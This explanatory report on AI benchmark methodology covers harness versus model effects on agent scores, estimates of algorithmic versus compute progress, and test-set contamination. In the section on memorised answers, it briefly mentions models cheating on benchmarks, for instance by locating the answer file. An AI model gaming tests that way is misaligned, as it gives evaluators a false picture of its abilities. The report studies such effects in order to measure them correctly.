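On average, the harness term and the interaction together make up 24.3% of the variance. This figure is somewhat too high because averaging three runs leaves some noise, which the formula counts as interaction. In a design of this size, noise alone would produce an interaction about a third as large as the run-noise share, or about 6% of the variance on average. That is half of the reported interaction. For clinical data workflows, noise could account for nearly all of the interaction.

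Some of the interaction is still too large to be noise. On the browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 26% of the time in Claude Code and never in Codex, while Qwen3.6 succeeded 47% of the time in Claude Code and 42% in Codex. No harness was best for every model. The best harness led the second best by more than the choice of tasks could explain in only 2 of the 20 combinations of model and kind of task. In both, the model was GPT-OSS-120B and the best harness was Claude Code.

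A harness often affects whether the agent delivers an answer at all. For clinical calculation and long records, the share of attempts that ended with an answer differed by as much as 54 percentage points between harnesses running the same model. On questions that every harness answered, average scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points, but those questions may have been easier.

Wang and colleagues also built their own simple harness and removed one mechanism at a time. One mechanism summarises old steps when the history grows too long. Without it, Qwen3.6's success rate on the browser tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, because the history outgrew the available space in 67 of 72 attempts. The researchers had deliberately made this space small. The commercial and open-source harnesses had more space and summarised old steps in only 2–5% of attempts, so summarising can't explain much of the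 difference between them.

Removing the planning tool from the same harness lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on browser tasks by 18 points but did not change Qwen3.6's. GPT-OSS-120B's rate fell because it took far fewer steps when the harness no longer showed it a plan.

### A 34-point gap and a 0.3% share

Other studies seem to disagree about how much the harness matters. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests models in more than one harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites its results for SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-Agent, a harness for programming, but only 34% in the general-purpose HAL Generalist. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%. Each gap is 17 tasks, too many to attribute to chance.

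In contrast, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the harness explained almost none of the variance in success. They ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks, after repairing or removing faulty ones, and counted one attempt per task for each combination of model and harness. The task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29% and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36%. The other 65% includes luck and any advantage that a particular agent has on a particular task, because one attempt per task can't separate the two.

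In a third result, the harness accounted for 2.9% of the variance and the model for 0.8%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in each of the four harnesses that come with τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service test τ²-Bench. Each combination of model and harness was tested on 15 tasks, with one attempt per task. Changing the harness moved one model's success rate by 26.7 percentage points.

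The τ-bench result is weak evidence because 26.7 points is only four tasks out of 15. If all 180 outcomes were independent and neither factor mattered, the harness would still explain about 1.7% of the variance by chance, and the model about 1.1%. The model's measured share is no larger than this, and the harness's is not much larger. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found no significant differences and interpret the two shares only as a ranking, but even the ranking could change with more tasks.

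### What the shares are shares of

The 34-point gap and the 0.3% share are on different scales. Suppose that half of all attempts use one harness and half use another, with an average success rate of 50%. If the two success rates differ by d, each is d/2 from the average, so the harness contributes a variance of d²/4. An outcome that is 1 half the time and 0 half the time has a variance of 1/4. The share that the harness explains is therefore

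(d²/4) / (1/4) = d²

When the average success rate is 50%, a gap of 10 points explains 0.10² = 1% of the variance, and a gap of 34 points explains 0.34², or about 12%. For a gap d and an average success rate p, the share is d² / (4p(1 − p)). The shares in these examples are small because a single attempt either succeeds or fails, so most of the variance comes from the difficulty of the task and from luck. Most people would still call a 10-point gap large, since it means solving ten more tasks out of every hundred.

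In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the average success rate was about 94%, and the harnesses' averages ranged from 92.2% to 95.2%. These differences explain only about 0.3% of the variance in single attempts. But the choice of harness can still matter for a particular model. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, solved 91.6% of the tasks in one harness and 84.1% in another, so changing the harness nearly doubled its failures, from 54 to 102. The harness also affected token use. Kimi K3 used about 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, although its success rates differed by only 1.6 points.

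MedicalHarness reports larger shares partly because Wang and colleagues average over tasks first, which removes differences in difficulty and most of the luck. Published scores allow the same calculation for SWE-Bench Pro V2 and for a smaller experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who ran three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, twice each, with an average success rate of 58%. The table gives the shares in percent and leaves run noise out of the MedicalHarness total.

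| Study | Variance of | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | single attempts | 2.65 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Dan and colleagues | average scores | 80.3 | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | average scores | 70.3 | 15.2 | 14.5 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | single attempts | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | average scores | 2.9 | 87.5 | 9.5 |

On the same scale, SWE-Bench Pro V2 and MedicalHarness give roughly the same result: the model matters several times as much as the harness. In the smaller experiment, the harness accounts for nearly all the variance in average scores but less than 1% of the variance in single attempts. A small share of the variance in single attempts is therefore not evidence that the harness is unimportant.

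### The choice of models and harnesses

The smaller experiment found the opposite, that the harness mattered more than the model, because it compared similar models in very different harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard. Their harnesses ranged from a minimal one, without retries or checks, to one that checked its own work and could return to an earlier state. Changing the harness changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while the models' average scores differed by less than 2 points. Variance between harnesses was 7.8 times variance between models, though the researchers don't claim that this ratio is universal.

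They argue that the harness often matters more than the model when the models are about equally capable and the tasks are long. They count six cases in which two models swapped ranks when the harness changed. Three of these depend on a gap of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200. The experiment shows that the harness can matter more than the model, but it gives much weaker evidence that the harness changes which of these models is best.

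The choice of models affected the ratio in MedicalHarness too. On the task of finding facts in long records, variance between harnesses was 0.64 times variance between models when all five models were included, and 1.45 times when only the three models in the study's main comparison were included. Adding a very weak model or harness will increase that component's share of the variance.

Leaderboards cover more harnesses than these experiments, but with fewer controls. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compares results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For the 20 models with results in at least three harnesses, the median gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6's scores ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 76.4% in a harness called Meta-Harness.

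Other differences between submissions, such as prompts and model settings, may account for part of these gaps. The gap between best and worst also tends to grow with the number of harnesses tried. A more elaborate harness does not always help much. On the full set of 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a harness of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a much larger one.

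### How far a ranking of models can be trusted

A leaderboard usually has results for only some pairs of model and harness. To estimate how well such incomplete results would predict the ranking in other harnesses and on other tasks, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use generalisability theory, a method for studying educational and psychological tests that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It treats a measurement as reliable if differences between models are large compared with variation from the choice of tasks and harnesses:

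reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h))

M is the variance of the models' underlying ability across tasks and harnesses. T measures how much the models' relative advantages vary between tasks, H measures how much they vary between harnesses, and R is the remaining variation. The test uses t tasks and h harnesses. The formula omits any harness effect that is the same for every model, because it doesn't change the ranking.

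Suppose that M, T and H are all 1 and R is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two harnesses, reliability is 0.64. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because the harness term stays at 1/2. Running the same 50 tasks in four harnesses would raise it to 0.78.

Hardy and colleagues applied the method to 29,923 attempts on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete agents, each a model in a particular harness, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Reliability is the square of the correlation between measured and underlying performance, so the range for models corresponds to correlations of about 0.38 to 0.92. Agent rankings are more reliable because differences due to the harness count as part of what the test should measure.

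They also estimated how similarly two harnesses would rank the same models on the same tasks, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. The estimate was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, which asks them to use websites. Adding any number of similar tasks to a benchmark would raise the reliability of its model ranking by at most 0.097. For Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

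These estimates are less certain than those from a fully crossed experiment would be. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, which is very few for estimating how much harnesses vary. The 95% interval for agreement between harnesses on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The existing data therefore can't support a confident ranking of models on that benchmark, but a larger study might find that harnesses agree quite well.

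Combining benchmarks should help when ranking models on many kinds of tasks. Hardy and colleagues project that, with the total number of tasks held fixed, reliability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. A ranking based on the combined estimates also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a ranking based on plain average scores. Three of these comparisons included only six or seven models, so the advantage is uncertain. Even in the combined ranking, many neighbouring models were almost equally likely to be the better one.

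### A fixed harness or the best one

Suppose a benchmark's organisers test one model twice on the same tasks. The model scores 63% in their standard harness, which is not tailored to any developer's models, and 100% in a harness that uses the model developer's own features for managing context.

If a headline gives only the higher score, readers could compare it with another model's score in the standard harness and credit this model with 37 points that came from a change of software. The two scores don't show whether other models would gain as much from similar features, so they can't separate the general benefit of the second harness from its interaction with this model. They show how well the model performs in each harness, which is useful if the headline names the harness.

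Running every model in one fixed harness shows which model does better in that harness. Any difference in score then comes from the model or from how well it suits the harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard harness on SWE-bench Pro, the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that standard harness. If each developer had used its own harness, differences between harnesses could easily have outweighed those between models.

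A fixed harness can still favour some models. In one version of Wang and colleagues' harness, a model had to search for each tool and then call it through a special command. Qwen3.6 often called the tool by its own name instead, and the harness rejected the call. On clinical calculation, this happened in 95 of 96 attempts and tripled token use, although the score did not change. Training a model to use such a command would give it an advantage that might disappear in other software.

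A fixed harness can also hide the differences between models that it is meant to reveal. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, which tests models on collecting trade records from an unreliable source. Its original harness automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. All seven models tested in this harness produced identical, correct records. When the models had to do this work themselves, four still scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and two scored zero.

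Even the harder version measures more than judgment. Llama 3.3 70B collected about 83% of the records when software handled part of the job, but submitted an empty file in the broader test without that help. Its score of zero therefore reflects trouble copying out and submitting the data, as well as trouble deciding what to collect.

Testing each model in its best harness measures how well it can perform when set up properly. Buyers who will use a model in its developer's own software need this figure, as does anyone estimating the most a model can do. But comparing models this way also reflects how much effort went into each harness. Dan and colleagues ran most Claude and GPT models in their developers' harnesses and the other models in a simple common one, so their main table ranks combinations of model, settings and harness.

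Choosing the best of several harnesses also selects for luck. If five harnesses are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the five will be about 3.5 points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another. Claiming that one model is better across harnesses requires testing both models in several. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose two models in two harnesses as the minimum. That is enough to reveal a large interaction between model and harness, but not enough to show how the models would rank in a typical harness.

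## Dividing progress among compute, algorithms and data

Researchers can run an old model and a new one in the same harness, but they can't easily tell which changes mattered, because over several years developers bought more computing power, improved their algorithms and collected better training data all at once. To divide the credit, researchers usually convert every improvement into one unit, training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of an innovation is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If a new method needs a tenth as much compute as the old one, its gain is 10. The effective compute of a developer who uses the new method is then ten times the compute actually used, because the old method would have needed that much for the same result.

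### Splitting a product

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain, and only sums can be divided into shares. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Suppose that in a year physical compute grows 5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. Compute's share of the growth is

log 5 / log 15 = 59%

If efficiency grows 6-fold instead, the share is log 5 / log 30, or 47%. The logarithm also suits the data because capability tends to rise by about the same amount each time compute grows by the same factor.

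The growth rate of compute is better known than that of algorithmic efficiency. One widely used estimate is that compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. Estimates for efficiency range from about 2-fold to 60-fold a year, so whether compute or algorithms contributed more depends on which estimate is right.

Data has no separate term here. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of text, so training on more text counts as more compute. Training on better text lowers the compute needed for a given level of performance, so it counts as algorithmic progress.

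### Regression on historical models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token of a text better. They started from a known scaling law:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to be estimated. To include progress, the adjusted formula replaces N and D with effective values that grow by a fixed percentage each year. A newer model therefore counts as if it were larger and had been trained on more text than it was.

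They tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Physical compute doubled about every 6 months over the same period. Compute's share of the growth is therefore 8.4 / (8.4 + 6), or 58%, with a range of 43% to 70% across the interval for the halving time.

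Between 2014 and 2023, these rates compound to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency and a million-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues caution that no pair of models in their data shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. Few people trained an old design with a huge amount of compute, so the 22,000-fold figure comes from extrapolating the trend.

They also calculated Shapley shares for the fall in prediction error between particular models, and attributed 60–95% of it to scaling. Between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, for example, more parameters and more text accounted for 93%. These shares are not comparable with the 58%, which is a share of the growth in effective compute.

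It is hard to separate the sources with this regression because developers introduced better algorithms and larger budgets together. The regression also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, software quality is an omitted variable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes Parker Whitfill's argument that this could bias the estimate in either direction and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. The post, whose author worked on the 2024 study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

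### Model families on the capability scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by a partly different team, uses the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in place of loss. Ho and colleagues relate each model's capability to its training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe, which includes algorithms and data. To separate the two, the paper estimates k only within families of models that share a recipe but differ in size. Three families had enough data, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each.

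The average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so better recipes would account for a little over half of that.

The weak point of this estimate is k, which measures how much capability rises with compute. It was 0.20 for Llama 2, which implies a 4-fold annual gain from algorithms, and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which implies a 20-fold gain. A lower k implies faster algorithmic progress because compute then accounts for less of the observed improvement. Across the three model families, the 95% intervals run from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

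Other methods applied to the same scores gave different answers. Estimating k from all models at once gave a gain of about 3-fold, which is probably too low because models with more compute also tend to have better recipes. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20-fold. Comparing individual models directly gave anything from 2-fold to 400-fold. Direct comparisons can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold.

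### The cost of catching up

The highest estimate comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold on an average that gives more weight to the levels the author trusted more.

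The results for single levels range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, and the largest comes from six models released within seven months. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that a method with such a spread is unreliable. He also blamed the result on two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When the post's author removed both, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so Shah withdrew that part of his criticism. He agreed that 3-fold is too low for catch-up progress. The post's author guessed 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

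Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers who are behind can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. This is called distillation, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. According to Epoch AI, the distilled language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, which was possible only because the original already existed. The catch-up rate is useful for predicting how soon smaller developers will match today's best models, but it would overstate the role of algorithms in producing those models.

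### Retraining without the innovations

All of these estimates infer the effect of algorithms from models that also differed in other ways. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead trained small models with and without particular innovations. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

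Most of the gains were small. A better way of rescaling the values inside the network gave a 1.87-fold gain, a newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) 1.67-fold, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) 1.17-fold. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made a difference of less than 5%.

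The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components to roughly their 2017 versions, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. This rose to 2.7-fold when they compared single training runs instead of fitted curves, so the size of the overlap is uncertain. In a similar comparison, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before the Transformer, while the separate gains multiplied to 21.7. Multiplying published gains for many innovations will therefore tend to overestimate their combined effect.

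Even with generous allowances from other studies for better data and other changes they had not tested, the total stayed below 100-fold. The 2024 regression had implied 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suspected that the difference was due to the size of their models, so they trained each design at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the results:

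loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. If an LSTM trained with compute C performs as well as a Transformer trained with C/f, the two curves imply that the gain f grows in proportion to

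C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute makes the Transformer's gain over the LSTM about 1.9 times as large. The gain was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. The Transformer with 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the later components appear to save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

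A second innovation, the Chinchilla scaling rule, also matters more at large scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on more parameters. Two years later, the Chinchilla study found that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla equations, rather than experiments, to calculate how much compute a developer would have wasted by following the older advice.

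They then extrapolated everything to the typical compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations.

| Change | Gain | log₁₀ of gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All others | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two innovations account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Most of the remaining factor of 2.6 is an estimate, taken from other studies, of the contribution from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

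### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, and the extrapolation runs to compute budgets more than 10,000 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their answer depends on the gap between the two exponents. When they made the gap 25% smaller or larger but held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they let that loss change too, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of the total in every case. That finding is much firmer than the 3,360-fold estimate, although it covers only the innovations included in the calculation.

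The estimated gap between LSTMs and Transformers could be too large or too small. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and little time on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. But all the models processed only 128 tokens at a time, and Transformers may have a greater advantage on longer passages. The 2024 regression estimated the Transformer's gain at just 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. It treated the gain as nearly constant, so it couldn't have detected strong growth with scale.

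The table converts the estimates to annual rates. The last column assumes that compute grows 5-fold a year.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 | 62% |
| Ho and colleagues, *Rosetta Stone* | 6 | 1 to 50 | 47% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.3 to 3.8 | 68% |
| MIRI, catching up | 16 to 57 | 2 to 200 | – |

The first two ranges come from statistical intervals, the third comes from changing one assumption, and the last is the author's personal guess. The studies also cover different years and kinds of training, so averaging the ranges would not give a better estimate.

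### Why the credit has no fixed division

The logarithmic split works only if an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose that a new design multiplies effective compute by 10 at the old budget and by 100 at a budget 1,000 times larger. Adopting both the new design and the larger budget multiplies effective compute by 1,000 × 100 = 100,000, or five factors of ten.

The split depends on which source we count first, as with any joint gain. The new design contributes one of the five factors (20%) if we count it first and two (40%) if we count the budget first. Its Shapley value, the average over the two orders, is 30%.

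The baseline also affects the measured speed of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same algorithm but increasing amounts of compute. Compared with an LSTM of equal performance, the models' efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the gain stays at 2-fold. An analyst who used the LSTM as the baseline would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even though the algorithm hadn't changed.

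The 2024 regression could have the same error, since it models efficiency as a function of time and compute budgets rose steadily through the period. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate has a similar weakness because it uses the same k at every date. Ho and colleagues wanted to test whether progress depended on scale but had too few frontier models at very different budgets. If the gains depend on scale, developers with small budgets have benefited much less from new algorithms than the headline rates imply. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give in computer hardware over ten years.

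### What is missing for data and post-training

None of these studies measures the contribution of data quality separately. The 2024 regression estimates how much less text newer models need, but the reduction could come from better text or from algorithms that learn more from it. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same dataset, so their experiments exclude the effect of data quality. They cite a large comparison in which most historical web-text datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while the developers of a newer dataset claimed a 10-fold gain.

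Epoch AI suspects that data account for much of the measured progress. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a 10-fold gain each year would make it about a million times as efficient. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Meanwhile, developers moved from raw web pages to filtered and partly synthetic text aimed at the tasks they cared about, and they now spend billions of dollars on data. But studies that try to leave out distilled models and synthetic data still find fast progress, so data may not be the whole explanation.

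Estimates based on benchmark scores also count any gain from training on test-like data as progress. As a rough check for this, the *Rosetta Stone* paper estimated capabilities once from benchmarks whose results developers publish and again from benchmarks whose results they don't. Estimates from the first set were 0.12 units higher, equal to two to three months of frontier progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Measuring data's share of progress directly would require a crossed experiment, with old and new algorithms each trained on old and new data at several levels of compute.

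Post-training, which includes everything developers do to a model after its initial training on text, is an even larger gap. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that improvements increasingly come from this stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. The 2024 regression and the retraining experiments leave out post-training. The two benchmark-based estimates include some of its effect on scores, but developers publish too little about the compute it uses for anyone to estimate a reliable trend.

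According to an Epoch AI post, on some science and mathematics tests early reasoning models matched conventional models trained with about ten times as much compute, although this comparison leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer. One guess in the post is that overall efficiency, including post-training, grows 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. If total training compute grew 5-fold a year, compute's share of progress would be 41% at the central guess and between 29% and 70% across the interval.

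## Memorised answers, test-specific training and cheating

A benchmark score can rise in at least three ways that have little to do with ability. A model may have seen the test questions in training and remember the answers. Its developer may have trained it on thousands of similar questions, so that it is used to that kind of question without having seen the test. Or the model may cheat, for example by finding the file that contains the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls the leaking of test questions into training data "benchleaking" and calls training toward a benchmark without seeing its test set "benchmaxxing".

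Memorisation, test-specific training and cheating each call for a different comparison. Researchers isolate memorisation by comparing a model's scores on leaked and fresh questions, or by training a model with and without the leaked questions. They isolate test-specific training by giving every model the same practice before the test, and cheating by closing the loophole and rerunning the same tasks.

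### What a leak adds to a score

Suppose that 20% of a test's questions have leaked, and that a model remembers all the leaked answers but could have solved 60% of those questions anyway. The leak adds

0.20 × (100% − 60%) = 8 points

A weaker model that could have solved only 10% of the leaked questions would gain 18 points from the same leak. Researchers can find leaked questions by searching the training data, but they can't tell from the search how many the model has memorised or how many it could have solved without help.

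*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models for leaks without searching their training data, by showing each model a few examples from a benchmark and letting it continue the text. Some models wrote out further test examples, with questions, options and answers that were not in the prompt. The paper then recalculated each model's scores on 20 benchmarks with every leaked example marked wrong. The average fell by 16.6 points for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, by 5.0 for MiMo-V2.5-Base, and by no more than 1.5 for the other two, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base. This correction also removes credit for any leaked question that the model could have solved anyway. In the example above, it would take away 20 points, although the leak added only 8. The 16.6 points are therefore an upper limit on the effect of the leaks that the paper found, but there may be other leaks that the model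 did not recite.

Testing a model on fresh questions helps estimate what it can do without memorised answers. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of brain-scan classification, trains each model once and tests it on three sets of images: the official test set, the same set without images that duplicate others in the benchmark, and an outside collection. The difference between the first two scores measures how much the duplicates help. According to the audit, a difference near zero does not prove that the benchmark is sound, because the remaining test images could still be easier than new ones, for example if they come from the same scanners as the training images.

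Fresh questions must also be as hard as the old ones, or researchers can mistake a drop in scores caused by harder questions for evidence that the model had memorised the old answers. Some trading benchmarks avoid this problem by masking the names of stocks while keeping the underlying data the same.

### Training with and without the leaked questions

A more direct method is to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data include leaked test questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and six mathematics and science benchmarks. They leaked a random half of each benchmark's questions, along with solutions written by a stronger model. They then trained some copies on clean data using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and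 is rewarded for right answers. The table gives the average score on the six benchmarks, in percent.

| Training on written solutions | Before reinforcement learning | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 38.4 | 40.5 |
| Clean data and leaked questions | 47.2 | 45.6 |
| Difference | 8.8 | 5.0 |

The untrained model scored about 27%, so clean training added 11 points and the leak added another 9. Wang and colleagues report that 7.1 points of inflation remained after reinforcement learning, but they compare the leaked copy after reinforcement learning with a clean copy that had none. When both copies get the same reinforcement learning, the difference is 5.0 points.

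The size of the effect varied between models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the leak raised the average before reinforcement learning by 7.4 points, from 33.3% to 40.7%. When Wang and colleagues gave four finished reasoning models a last round of training on leaked questions alone, their averages rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment in the other direction in *Olmo 3*, a paper on a language model with fully public training data. They searched the data for short sequences of words from benchmarks, checked the text around each match, and removed documents with enough overlap. Much of the contamination came from existing public datasets, some of which contained complete test sets. They then compared two 100-billion-token runs of midtraining, a late stage of training on carefully chosen text, with and without the contaminated documents.

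Scores on DROP and SQuAD, which test reading, and on Minerva, which tests mathematics, fell substantially when the leak was removed. Scores on a set of LeetCode programming problems were close to zero with or without the leak, and a multiple-choice version of SQuAD was so easy that the leak made no difference. The training data had contained all of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, yet the model scored higher on it after the leak was removed. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and explained that the leaked questions were in a different format from those in the test.

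The fall in some scores may overstate the role of memory. Ettinger and colleagues removed every part of each benchmark from the training data, including more than 60,000 of DROP's official training examples. A model can legitimately learn how to answer DROP questions from these, so part of the fall on DROP may come from losing them rather than from losing memorised answers.

A leak that seems harmless at one stage of training can affect scores later. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compares contaminated and clean models at several stages. Their GSM8K scores hardly differed after pre-training, but a gap appeared after both were fine-tuned on example answers and then trained with reinforcement learning. Programming benchmarks showed the same pattern. The tests that found no GSM8K effect in Olmo 3 were run before this later training, so an effect might have appeared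 afterwards.

The same study tested the models on other benchmarks of the same abilities. Fine-tuning widened the gap on the leaked benchmark but not on the others, as expected if the contaminated model had only remembered answers. Reinforcement learning improved the contaminated model on the other benchmarks too. The paper suggests this was because the leaked questions were good practice material and contained exactly the same instructions as the evaluation. Some of the gain from a leak can therefore be real ability, although the model acquired it unfairly.

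### Whether leaks change rankings

If a leak of test questions raises every model's score by the same amount, it exaggerates progress but doesn't change the ranking. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) separates the uniform part of contamination from the part that differs between models, and finds that contamination was largely uniform across 47 public models. It calibrates its method on 74 versions of Llama 2 7B with known contamination, such as training on the original test questions or on paraphrases. For comparison, some versions were trained only on a benchmark's official training questions.

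This result may not hold for newer models. The corrections in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* differ by up to 15 points across four models, enough to change many rankings even if the true effects are only half as large. Contamination is also more likely to affect all models equally when it comes from web pages that every developer collects than when one developer deliberately adds a benchmark to its training data.

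### Gains from random rewards

In 2025 contamination became the leading explanation for a strange result in reinforcement learning. To train a model on mathematics, developers have it attempt each problem several times. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In a popular method called GRPO, each attempt then receives a relative score:

relative score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

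If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely.

Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved strikingly on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after training with random rewards. Such rewards should teach a model nothing useful, because right and wrong attempts both have an average relative score of zero. The model also improved when the rewards went to wrong answers. Llama models improved little or got worse. Many researchers were testing new training methods on Qwen2.5 models, so they may have credited their methods with gains that random rewards would also have produced.

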